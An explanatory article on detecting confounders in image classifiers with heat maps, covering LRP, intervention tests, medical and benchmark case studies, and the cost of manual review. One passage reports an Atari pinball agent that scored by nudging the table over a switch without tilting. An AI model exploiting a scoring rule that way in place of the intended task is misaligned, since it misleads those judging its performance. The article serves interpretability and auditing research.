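# Finding confounders with per-sample heat maps, and the cost of reviewing them by hand

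## Confounders, artifacts and heat maps

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "horse" or "car". Developers train it on labelled images, adjusting its parameters until the scores agree with the labels. Training does not specify which part of an image the classifier should use, and any feature that correlates with a label helps to lower the training error, even if it isn't part of the object. A classifier can therefore be accurate on images from one collection by relying on features that don't predict the label elsewhere. One way to detect this is to compute how much each pixel contributed to a single prediction and draw the result over the image as a heat map, so that a person can judge whether the classifier relied on the right thing. People have used such maps to find faults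 that accuracy figures did not show, but each map covers only one image and someone has to inspect it.

A confounder is a feature that correlates with the label in the data but is not a valid reason for the decision. This definition is looser than the one in causal inference, where a confounder is a common cause of two variables. An artifact is a confounder that comes from how people collected or processed the data, such as a watermark, a ruler beside a skin lesion, or the padding that makes a photograph square. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, cite a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific markers, which correlated with how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

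Some confounders are properties of the object being classified. In one dataset from the same study, the classifier must sort images of ovarian follicles into "primordial" and "growing". The valid criterion is the number of cell layers around the follicle, but size also predicts the label fairly well, because 776 of the 931 primordial follicles are small and 459 of the 576 growing ones are large. Only someone who knows the biology can tell that size is the wrong criterion.

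Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, but in 1907 it turned out to be responding to the examiner's body language. A Clever Hans decision is a prediction, often a correct one, that rests on a confounder. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied the name to classifiers including one that recognised many horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. Other researchers use "shortcut learning" or "spurious correlations" to mean much the same thing.

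Networks learn such shortcuts because they tend to fit simple features before complicated ones, and a tag that always looks the same is simpler than a horse in varying poses. The shortcut is also hard to detect from the classifier's answers alone. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) contrasts it with a backdoor, a trigger pattern that an attacker plants in training images while changing their labels. A backdoor overrides everything else in the image, whereas a Clever Hans artifact has a much weaker influence and almost always appears alongside genuine signs of the class, so the classifier's answer usually looks reasonable.

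### Why test accuracy misses the fault

Developers usually split one collection of images into training, validation and test sets. If the horse images in the collection carry a watermark, it appears in all three sets. A classifier that relies on the watermark then does as well on the test images as on the training images, so its test accuracy is correct for that collection but misleading for images from other sources.

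Text classifiers can rely on confounders too. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Its predictions depended partly on the word "Posting", which has no connection with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism class.

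Group accuracy is the usual remedy once the confounder is known. It means computing accuracy separately for each combination of class and confounder value, and then reporting the average over the groups or the figure for the worst one. Take 1,000 test images, half of them horses, and a classifier that answers "horse" whenever it finds a source tag and never otherwise:

| | Source tag | No source tag |
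|---|---|---|
| Horse | 490 images, all correct | 10 images, all wrong |
| No horse | 10 images, all wrong | 490 images, all correct |

Ordinary accuracy is 980 out of 1,000, or 98%. The four group accuracies are 100%, 0%, 0% and 100%, so the average group accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing, and the worst-group accuracy is zero. Delzer and Bender built the proportions in the table into several of their datasets, and one of the networks they trained this way had 97.5% validation accuracy but 51.1% average group accuracy on test data.

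The grouping comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, who formed one group for every pair of a label and a value of the suspect attribute. Their Waterbirds dataset pastes photographs of birds onto backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test images but only 60.0% in the worst group. It classified every training image correctly, because a large network can memorise 56 exceptions, so training accuracy by group would not have revealed the problem either.

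The gap comes mostly from training, not from birds that are hard to classify. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 91.4% worst-group accuracy and 93.5% mean accuracy for group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. But group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation image, so somebody must already know that the background is the problem. Measuring group accuracy also requires knowing the confounder, so neither helps with a watermark that nobody has noticed.

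### Local and global explanations

Explanation methods are meant to show why a model produced a given score. A local explanation covers the prediction on one sample, most often as a heat map. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across many samples, such as all the images of a class.

At first sight the global kind seems the better tool for an audit, since a confounder is a fault of the model and not of one picture. The best-known method for testing named concepts shows the difficulty. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", an analyst

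1. collects a set of striped images (about 30 sufficed in some of the experiments) and a set of random ones;
2. feeds both sets through the network and records the activations, the internal values, at one chosen layer;
3. trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, and takes the direction perpendicular to its boundary as the concept activation vector (CAV) for "striped";
4. computes, for each zebra image, whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score.

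The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which moving the network's activations in the concept's direction would raise the zebra score. Because any set of images yields some direction, Kim and colleagues retrain the direction, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from one half.

All of this depends on the first step. To test for a source tag the analyst needs pictures of source tags, and nobody collects those without already suspecting them. Anders and colleagues rule out global methods of this type for the discovery stage on exactly that ground. (Some global methods need no named concept: Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, generated an artificial image that maximises the score of a class. The analyst must then work out what the resulting picture shows.)

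A heat map can reveal an unexpected artifact because it scores every pixel in an image, so nobody has to decide in advance where to look. Kim and colleagues object that each map covers only one image, so people must review the images by hand before they can conclude anything about the class.

Averaging the maps does not solve this problem. Lapuschkin and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises ships. The wheelhouse matters most in some images and the sails or the bow in others, but the average of all the maps shows only that the important region is the middle of the picture.

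### Attribution in a linear model

Attribution means giving each input feature a score for its contribution to one output. For example, a linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the products. Suppose a linear horse detector has three features, with learned weights of 1.0 for horse shape, 0.5 for a fence and 2.0 for a source tag. Image A has a source tag and shows a fairly clear horse with no fence. Image B has no tag and shows a slightly clearer horse behind a fence.

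| Feature | Weight | Value in A | Contribution in A | Value in B | Contribution in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse shape | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fence | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Source tag | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | | 2.8 | | 1.4 |

A feature's contribution is its weight times its value. Practitioners regularly inspect this product when they debug linear models, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. In image A, the tag contributes 2.0 of the 2.8 points, or 71%. A heat map of A would be brightest in the corner where the tag sits, and a reviewer would almost certainly notice it.

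Image B has no tag, so the tag contributes nothing to its score. Its map shows the horse and, more faintly, the fence. A reviewer might wonder about the fence, but could not tell from this map that the tag has the largest weight in the model. If the detector labels any image scoring above 1 as "horse", it gets both images right. It would also label a picture containing only a tag as "horse", because that picture scores 2.0, more than the real horse in B.

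An artifact appears only in the heat maps of samples that contain it, so a clean map rules out reliance on an artifact for one prediction, but not for the model as a whole. Delzer and Bender likewise note that some explanations of deep networks look valid even though the network relies on a confounder, because not every input contains it. The number of maps a reviewer has to open therefore depends on the artifact's prevalence, which is the share of the class's samples in which the model relies on it.

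If a model has only three features, a reviewer can read the list of weights instead of looking at the images. This doesn't work for a deep network, because it has millions of weights, none of which corresponds to "source tag", and the importance of any given pixel changes from one image to the next.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, extended this kind of bookkeeping to networks with many layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. It obeys a conservation rule:

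$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $f(x)$ is the network's score for the class in question, and $R_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$. The pixel relevances add up to $f(x)$, just as the contributions in the table add up to 2.8. The relevances within each intermediate layer also add up to $f(x)$. Positive relevance is evidence for the class, and negative relevance is evidence against it. Because relevances are additive, a reviewer can also sum them over a region, such as the corner with the tag, to see how much of the score came from there.

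The step from one layer to the layer below follows the propagation formula:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j \qquad \text{with} \qquad z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$$

- $i$ is a neuron in the lower layer, nearer the pixels, and $j$ a neuron in the layer above it.
- $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, which the previous step has already produced.
- $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $w_{ij}$ the weight of the connection from $i$ to $j$.
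- $z_{ij}$ is therefore what $i$ contributed to $j$ when the network processed the image.
- $i'$ runs over all the neurons that feed $j$, so the fraction is the share of $j$'s input that came from $i$.
- The outer sum collects what $i$ receives from every neuron $j$ that it feeds.

Treating the horse detector as a single neuron gives the same values as the table. In image A, the contributions are 0.8, 0 and 2.0. Their sum is 2.8, which is also the relevance to distribute, so each feature's relevance equals its contribution. If the same neuron were in the middle of a larger network and only 1.4 units of relevance reached it from above, the tag would receive 2.0/2.8 of that, or 1.0, and the horse shape would receive 0.4. An input with zero activation receives no relevance in either case.

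LRP is a family of rules. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become very large. One variant therefore adds a small constant to the denominator, which means the total is only approximately conserved. Another counts only positive contributions. The choice of rule matters because conservation alone does not make a map meaningful. Bach and colleagues construct a rule that conserves the total exactly but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so it can never mark a pixel as evidence against the prediction.

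### How other attribution methods differ

Plain gradients, which Simonyan and colleagues turned into saliency maps, measure how much a small change in each pixel would change the class score. In a linear model the gradient is the weight, so the source tag would get 2.0 in both image A and image B, and the lesson about clean maps does not hold for these maps. Gradients lose this advantage in deep networks, where they vary with the image and can be zero for pixels that matter. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-variable network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input does, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output is due entirely to the input.

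Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. It scales them so that the scores sum to the difference between the network's outputs for the image and the baseline. With a baseline of zero, it reproduces the linear table. Sundararajan and colleagues also object that LRP can produce different maps for two networks with identical outputs for every input, which cannot happen with integrated gradients.

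*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes a heat map from the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It weights that layer's feature maps by their average gradients, adds them and keeps the positive part. The resulting map is specific to the class but coarse. For the widely used VGG network it is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so it may locate a small tag only roughly.

LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, does not need access to the network's internals. It greys out random combinations of image patches, records how the prediction changes, and fits a small linear model whose weights become the patch scores. It only scores patches of the image it is given, so it cannot score a source tag that is absent from that image.

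## From a suspicious heat map to a confirmed confounder

Strong relevance in an unexpected part of an image suggests a confounder but doesn't confirm one. The reviewer still needs evidence that the model's output depends on the feature and that the feature is not a valid reason for the decision. An experiment can test the dependence, but judging validity requires knowledge of the task and of how the data was collected.

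### The review procedure

Published investigations go through roughly the following steps, although not always in this order.

1. Choose the samples. These should include correct and confident predictions as well as errors, and at least some of the images must contain the artifact for the later steps to find it.
2. Choose the output to explain. Each map explains one score. If a photograph shows a rider on a horse, the map for "person" and the map for "horse" can differ completely, and neither accounts for the other.
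3. Compute the map. It marks a region but doesn't show which property of that region matters, such as its colour, its shape or its position in the frame.
4. Look for relevance where it should not be. The reviewer needs some idea of where it should be, which is easy for horses and hard for tissue samples. This step misses confounders that lie on the object itself, such as the size of an ovarian follicle.
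5. Form a hypothesis that could turn out to be false. "The horse score rises when there is a source tag in the lower left corner" is testable, whereas "the model uses the background" is too vague.
6. Count how often the feature occurs in each class. If source tags are as common on cars as on horses, they can't help to separate the two, and the hypothesis is probably wrong. A large imbalance shows that a model could have lowered its training error by using the tag. It doesn't show that this particular model does so.
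7. Run an intervention test, which means adding or removing the suspected artifact and measuring how the prediction changes.

### The intervention test

Let $x$ be an image with the artifact and $x'$ the same image without it. The effect of the artifact on the model's score $f$ is

$$\Delta = f(x) - f(x')$$

A reviewer can measure this by removing the artifact from images of the class or by inserting it into images of other classes. The two versions can give different answers. Take a detector that adds the evidence from horse shape and source tag, but whose score can't exceed 1:

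| Image | Horse shape | Source tag | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse with tag | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same horse, tag removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same car, tag pasted on | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing the tag from the horse image doesn't change the score, because the horse shape is enough for the full score. Pasting the tag on the car image raises the score from 0 to 1. A reviewer who only tried removal would approve a model that classifies a car with the tag as a horse.

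The example also shows why a heat map can't replace the test. Under the LRP formula, the tag and the horse shape each receive half the relevance in the first image, yet removing either one leaves the score unchanged. In a linear model, a feature's relevance equals the drop in score when the feature is set to zero. This isn't guaranteed in a deep network, where a map can even mark an artifact that the model ignores.

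Editing an image has side effects too. Cutting out a tag leaves a patch that the reviewer must fill with something, and the model may react to the filling. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, controlled for this by making 1,000 random edits of the same size and comparing their effects with that of the real edit. They computed an empirical p-value:

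$$p = \frac{r+1}{n+1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of random edits, and $r$ is the number that moved the output further than the real edit did. If none of 1,000 random edits moved it further, $p$ is 1/1001, or about 0.001.

A successful test shows that the output depends on the artifact in the edited images. To learn how often this happens across the class, the reviewer has to repeat the test on many images. Some features, such as the overall look of images from one scanner, cannot be cut out. In those cases, researchers change the training data or test the model on images from elsewhere.

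### The source tag on horse images

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers long used as a benchmark for recognising 20 kinds of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016) used it to compare a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image classifier. The older method describes many small patches of the image, summarises how they differ from a set of typical patches, and passes the summary to a separate linear yes-or-no classifier for each kind of object.

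The measure of success was average precision, which is 100% when every image of the class ranks above every other image. The mean in the last row comes from the 2019 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues, which examined the same two models.

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% |

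The network was about 12 points better on average but only about one point better on horses. Judging by these figures alone, the two models seem to recognise horses about equally well.

The LRP maps did not support that conclusion. On an example image, the network's relevance was on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was concentrated in the lower left corner. On closer inspection, that corner contained a small copyright tag. Averaging the maps over a random sample of horse images gave the same bright corner, because the tag was always in about the same place.

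Lapuschkin and colleagues then searched the collection and found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of about 20% of the horse images. The collection had been public for almost a decade, and no one had reported the tags.

The researchers tested the tag's effect by removing it and by adding it. When they edited it out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The horse classifier had correctly rejected the original picture, but it reported a horse once the tag was added. The meadow was in both versions, so it can't account for the change.

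These tests show that the tag can determine the classification, but the only evidence is example images. The 2016 paper describes the effect of removing the tag but doesn't report how much the score drops, and the car test appears only in the 2019 study. The tag also can't explain all of the classifier's success, because about four fifths of the horse images don't have one. Many of those images are of jumping competitions, and their heat maps mark the hurdles as important.

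Lapuschkin and colleagues also tried to measure reliance on context without looking at individual maps. PASCAL VOC includes bounding boxes, which are rectangles that people drew around each object. The outside-inside ratio compares the relevance on either side of the box:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{mean relevance of the positive pixels outside the box}}{\text{mean relevance of the positive pixels inside the box}}$$

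The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats largely by the water below them, and its ratio for boats was 1.08. Its ratio for horses was only 0.40. Seven of the 20 classes had higher ratios, so a reviewer who used the ratio to decide where to look would have reached the horses late. The tag is small and most horse images lack it, so it has little effect on a class average.

Only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that it computes separate summaries for eight areas of the image, including the quadrants, which makes it easy to give weight to whatever is in one corner. The difference may also come from the network's earlier training on ImageNet, a much larger collection than PASCAL VOC with classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel". But the network's PASCAL VOC training images came from the 2012 edition and the classifier's from 2007, so the comparison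 doesn't isolate the effect of model type. The network also relied on a confounder in another class, the padding around aeroplane images.

### Planted biases in tissue images

Medical heat maps are harder to judge by eye, because a reviewer without training can't tell which parts of a tissue image should matter. Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, trained networks to tell tumour tissue from healthy tissue in stained microscope images and examined the networks with LRP. They tested three kinds of bias that they had planted or already knew about. The study therefore tests whether a known bias is visible in the maps, and seeing a known bias is easier than finding one that nobody suspects.

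The first bias affected a whole dataset of 2,116 breast tissue images, each 200 by 200 pixels. Each label described only the cell at the centre, whatever else was in the image. The trained network concentrated on the centre and sometimes missed tumour cells elsewhere. A single map of this kind is easy to misread, since a tumour cell at the centre is perfectly good evidence. The pattern was clearer when the researchers averaged the absolute relevance over the test set and compared the result with a second network, which they had trained on random crops so that the labelled cell was no longer always in the middle. The second network spread its relevance more evenly, and its AUC was 5% better. (AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.)

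For the second bias, the researchers put a 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner of every tumour image, in a colour close to that of the stain. It covered 25 of 40,000 pixels and was hardly visible in some images. The network reached 100% test accuracy because the test images also contained the square. Its heat maps marked the corner, and one affected image was enough to see this. Hägele and colleagues argue that such small artifacts need pixel-level maps instead of coarse ones like those of Grad-CAM.

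The third bias came from an omission in the training data. One network for skin melanoma was trained on images without any necrosis (dead tissue), which is common in real slides but has no bearing on whether a cell is cancerous. On slides with necrosis, its heat maps marked large dead areas as evidence of cancer. In five image sections, average relevance was positive in half of the necrotic regions. A network trained on images that included necrosis correctly distinguished it from tumour.

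In all three experiments, the maps showed where the fault was, and the comparison networks linked it to the training data. Using comparison networks is also an intervention, but it changes the training data instead of a finished image.

The study also found a possible confounder that nobody had planted. A pathologist had marked 3,961 cells in the melanoma test images, and the researchers checked how well the relevance matched the cancer cells. The match was poorer in two of the five sections, both of which contained lymphocytes, immune cells that often gather in tumours. The lymphocytes had received small positive relevance. Without those two sections, the AUC for picking out cancer cells rose to 94%. Hägele and colleagues warn that a classifier could learn to treat lymphocytes as a sign of cancer if the two usually occur together. They did not test whether adding or removing lymphocytes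 changes the prediction, so this remains a hypothesis for this network.

### Pneumonia models and the hospital behind the image

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) investigated a naturally occurring confounder. The study used 158,323 chest radiographs from three US sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Identifying whether an image came from Mount Sinai or NIH would therefore give a model a great deal of information about the label.

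They trained a network on Mount Sinai and NIH images together. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The AUC was also lower when they tested each source separately: 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Within one hospital system, knowing the hospital doesn't help to separate sick patients from healthy ones. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital system's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set.

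Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital system each image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The strongest spots on its heat maps included the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left and right. The network could also use many other parts of the image. The maps divided each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 regions per image were each enough for the network to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

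These maps come from the hospital network, not the pneumonia model. They show that information about the hospital is available almost everywhere in the image, but they can't show that the pneumonia model used it. They also suggest that erasing the tokens would be a poor intervention test, because a model could get the same information from other regions.

Zech and colleagues therefore changed the training data. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the two sources.

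| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the same two sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the models did on the two sources they were trained on, but none of that improvement carried over to Indiana. When the two sources had equal pneumonia rates, the models performed about as well on Indiana as on those sources. These results are much stronger evidence than the heat maps that the models relied on the hospital, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because it had only 39 pneumonia cases.

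Testing at a single hospital might not solve the problem. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient radiographs from those of its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed only after looking through the images by hand that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one group of images was stored with its colours inverted.

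### COVID-19 models and their shortcuts

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups built classifiers from whatever radiographs they could find. Typically, all the positive images came from one source and all the negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this design with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH.

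The resulting models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on radiographs from Valencia, Spain. Models trained on the Valencia images, where both classes came from the same region, had a similar loss when tested on images from the original sources. Simpler models didn't close the gap. Counting Spanish images as positive only when a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 didn't help either, so a difference in labelling is an unlikely cause.

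That evidence pointed to shortcuts but didn't identify them, so DeGrave and colleagues computed heat maps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps assigned some relevance to the lungs, as they should, but they also frequently highlighted the left and right markers, arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image, and the outline of the heart.

As a second source of hypotheses, the researchers used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Theirs learned to turn negative radiographs into convincing positive ones and the reverse. It changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of disease, but it also often added or removed markers and altered the image borders. Such a network can pick up differences spread across the whole image. On its own, it shows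 how the data differ, not which differences a classifier uses, so the researchers also ran the altered images through their classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the opposite class.

They then tested two of the suspected features directly. For the markers, they swapped those on one positive radiograph with those on one negative radiograph. The log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 in the positive image and rose by 13.85 in the negative one, which multiplied the negative image's odds by about a million. None of the 1,000 random swaps lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score more.

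The other feature was the position of the shoulders, which tended to be higher in the frame in positive images. When the researchers moved the shoulders of a negative image into the top corners, the log-odds rose by 6.57, which multiplied the odds by about 700. Again, only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. The heat maps had marked the shoulder region, but only this test showed that its position mattered.

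The maps also helped find a fault that the tests in other hospitals could have missed. Shoulder position differed between positive and negative images in the Spanish collection too, so a model that relied on it would keep some of its accuracy there. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that good results on external data are not enough to show that a model is detecting disease.

Even after one artifact is confirmed, others may still affect the model. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes cropping radiographs to the lungs, among other precautions, to remove such artifacts. Models trained to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia still learned to use differences between the data sources. Possible explanations include the patient's posture and the characteristics of individual X-ray machines, which cropping can't remove.

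### When a feature counts as invalid

An intervention test can show that a model relies on a feature, but whether that is a fault depends on what the model is for. For example, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a neural network that had learned to play the Atari game Video Pinball and scored higher than people do. Its heat maps marked the ball and the scoring switches but never the flippers, the paddles that a player normally uses to keep the ball in play. When they watched it play, they found that it controlled the ball entirely by nudging the table. It moved the ball back and forth over a switch to collect points indefinitely, and never nudged hard enough to trigger the tilt penalty.

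Whether the strategy is a fault depends on the task, which the heat maps don't show. The strategy is a valid and very good way to get a high score in this version of the game, but it is a fault if the task is to play pinball, because a real machine would soon register a tilt.

The same question arises with medical images, where more is at stake. Zech and colleagues discuss pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. The tubes are easy to see on a radiograph, so a classifier could learn to detect them instead of the collapsed lung. It might do well at every hospital that treats the condition this way. But in an emergency department, it could miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they don't have a tube yet.

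## How many heat maps a reviewer must see, and what that costs

Lapuschkin and colleagues call having experts read maps one by one laborious, costly and hard to scale. Anders and colleagues write that manual analysis requires "extreme amounts of explanations (per class)", and that its success depends on the examiner's perception and knowledge of the subject. According to Delzer and Bender, a reviewer who doesn't know whether a confounder is present has to examine many LRP maps before concluding that the model learned no invalid strategy.

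None of these statements includes a number. Most also come from people who propose alternatives. Lapuschkin is an author of both papers that describe manual review as costly, and both propose automating part of it. The claim is plausible, but it needs checking. The estimates below are calculations, not published findings. They combine a standard sampling formula with wages and viewing times that other researchers recorded for similar tasks.

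### The sampling formula

Suppose the model relies on an artifact in a share $p$ of a class's images, and a reviewer draws $n$ of the class's heat maps at random. Each map has a probability of $1-p$ of not showing the artifact, so the probability that all $n$ maps look clean is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected map, this must be 5% or less:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

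For small $p$, the answer is about $3/p$, because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. The table gives exact values and two harder cases, which are explained below.

| Prevalence | Maps needed to see one affected map | If the reviewer recognises only half of them | If the reviewer must see three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 29 | 30 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 628 |
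| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 6,294 |

About a fifth of the PASCAL VOC horse images have a source tag. If the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag whenever it was present, a reviewer who looked at heat maps for 14 random horse images would have had a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. With five maps, the chance would have been 67%. If only 1% of the images had the tag, the chance with 14 maps would have been 13%.

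A clean sample limits how common an artifact can be, but doesn't rule it out. If an artifact affected 1% or more of the images, 299 random maps would all look clean less than 5% of the time. After 100 clean maps, the corresponding limit is about 3%, so 38 images in a class of 1,300 could still be affected. Whether that is acceptable depends on where the model will be used, because an artifact that is rare in the training data could appear in every image from a new hospital or camera.

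The formula assumes that a class has unlimited images. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, so a reviewer who never draws the same image twice needs fewer maps than the formula gives (267 instead of 299 at a prevalence of 1%). If an artifact is so rare that it affects only one of the 1,300 images, the reviewer must view 1,235 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

### Missed artifacts, repeated patterns and many classes

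So far we have assumed that the reviewer recognises the artifact on every map that shows it. If the chance of recognising it is only $s$, then $ps$ replaces $p$ in the formula. At $s = 0.5$, the number of maps roughly doubles (third column of the table).

This correction only works if the misses are independent, as when a tired reviewer overlooks the confounder in one map but notices it in the next. Some misses are systematic. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected maps for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes by hand without noticing that the network relied on padding around aeroplanes. If a reviewer never considers that padding could matter, $s$ is close to zero on every map, and a larger sample doesn't help.

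One odd map may not be enough either. A single bright corner could be noise, and a reviewer might only suspect a pattern after the third. The number of affected maps in a random sample follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of seeing at least $k$ of them is

$$P(X \ge k) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

With $k = 3$, the number of maps required also roughly doubles. The two effects multiply, so at a prevalence of 1%, a reviewer who recognises half the affected maps and needs to recognise three would have to view about 1,260 maps, almost a whole ImageNet class.

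A reviewer must view more maps when there are more classes, because finding an artifact in the maps for horses does little to help find one in the maps for cars. With more classes, the reviewer is also more likely to miss at least one artifact. If each of 1,000 classes had its own artifact at 1% prevalence, a reviewer who viewed 299 maps per class would miss about 50 of the artifacts. To have a 95% chance of catching all 1,000, the reviewer can have only a 0.005% chance of missing the artifact in each class. That takes 986 maps per class under the formula, or about 690 if each class has 1,300 images and the reviewer never views the same one twice.

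### The price of crowd review

The cost depends mostly on how long a person looks at each map. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) paid crowd workers $0.10 per task, or about $8 an hour, to judge features that an ImageNet model had learned. This implies about 45 seconds per task. Each task included 15 visualisations and required a written reason, so a single heat map could take less time. But a reviewer looking for an unknown artifact could need longer, because the workers had a specific question to answer.

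Two studies of simpler tasks give faster rates. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) paid workers one cent per image to check whether a label was right, based on an estimated 5 seconds per image and a rate of $7.20 an hour. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) paid workers $1.50 to pick out the images that belonged to a class from 480 candidates, which took a median of nine minutes, or 1.1 seconds per image.

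| Rate taken from | Time and pay per map | 299 maps for each of 1,000 classes | All 1.28 million ImageNet training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a learned feature | 45 s, $0.10 | 3,740 hours, $29,900 | 16,000 hours, $128,000 |
| Checking a label | 5 s, $0.01 | 415 hours, $2,990 | 1,780 hours, $12,800 |
| Picking out images of a class | 1.1 s, $0.003 | 93 hours, $934 | 400 hours, $4,000 |

The fastest rate is almost certainly too optimistic. People recognise a familiar object at a glance, but a heat map reviewer has to compare the map with the photograph and decide whether the bright area makes sense. None of the three studies timed that task, so the actual time could differ from the 45-second estimate by a large factor.

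At 45 seconds per map, one person would need about eight years of full-time work to view the full set and almost two years to view the sample of 299 per class. These figures assume one reader per map and exclude platform fees, rejected work and follow-up tests. With five readers per map, the sample would cost $149,500 and the full set $640,000. Each heat map is also specific to one model, so a developer who retrains the network has to repeat the review.

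By the same calculation, a small benchmark is fairly inexpensive to review. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, so at 299 maps per class a reviewer must see 5,980 maps, which takes about 75 hours and costs $598 at 45 seconds per map. Manual review is therefore expensive mainly when there are many classes or the artifacts are rare.

### The price of specialist review

A crowd worker can tell that a source tag isn't part of a horse, but reviewing medical images requires someone who knows which features have clinical meaning. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that unusual model behaviour can be clinically valid but rare, so domain experts often have to inspect it.

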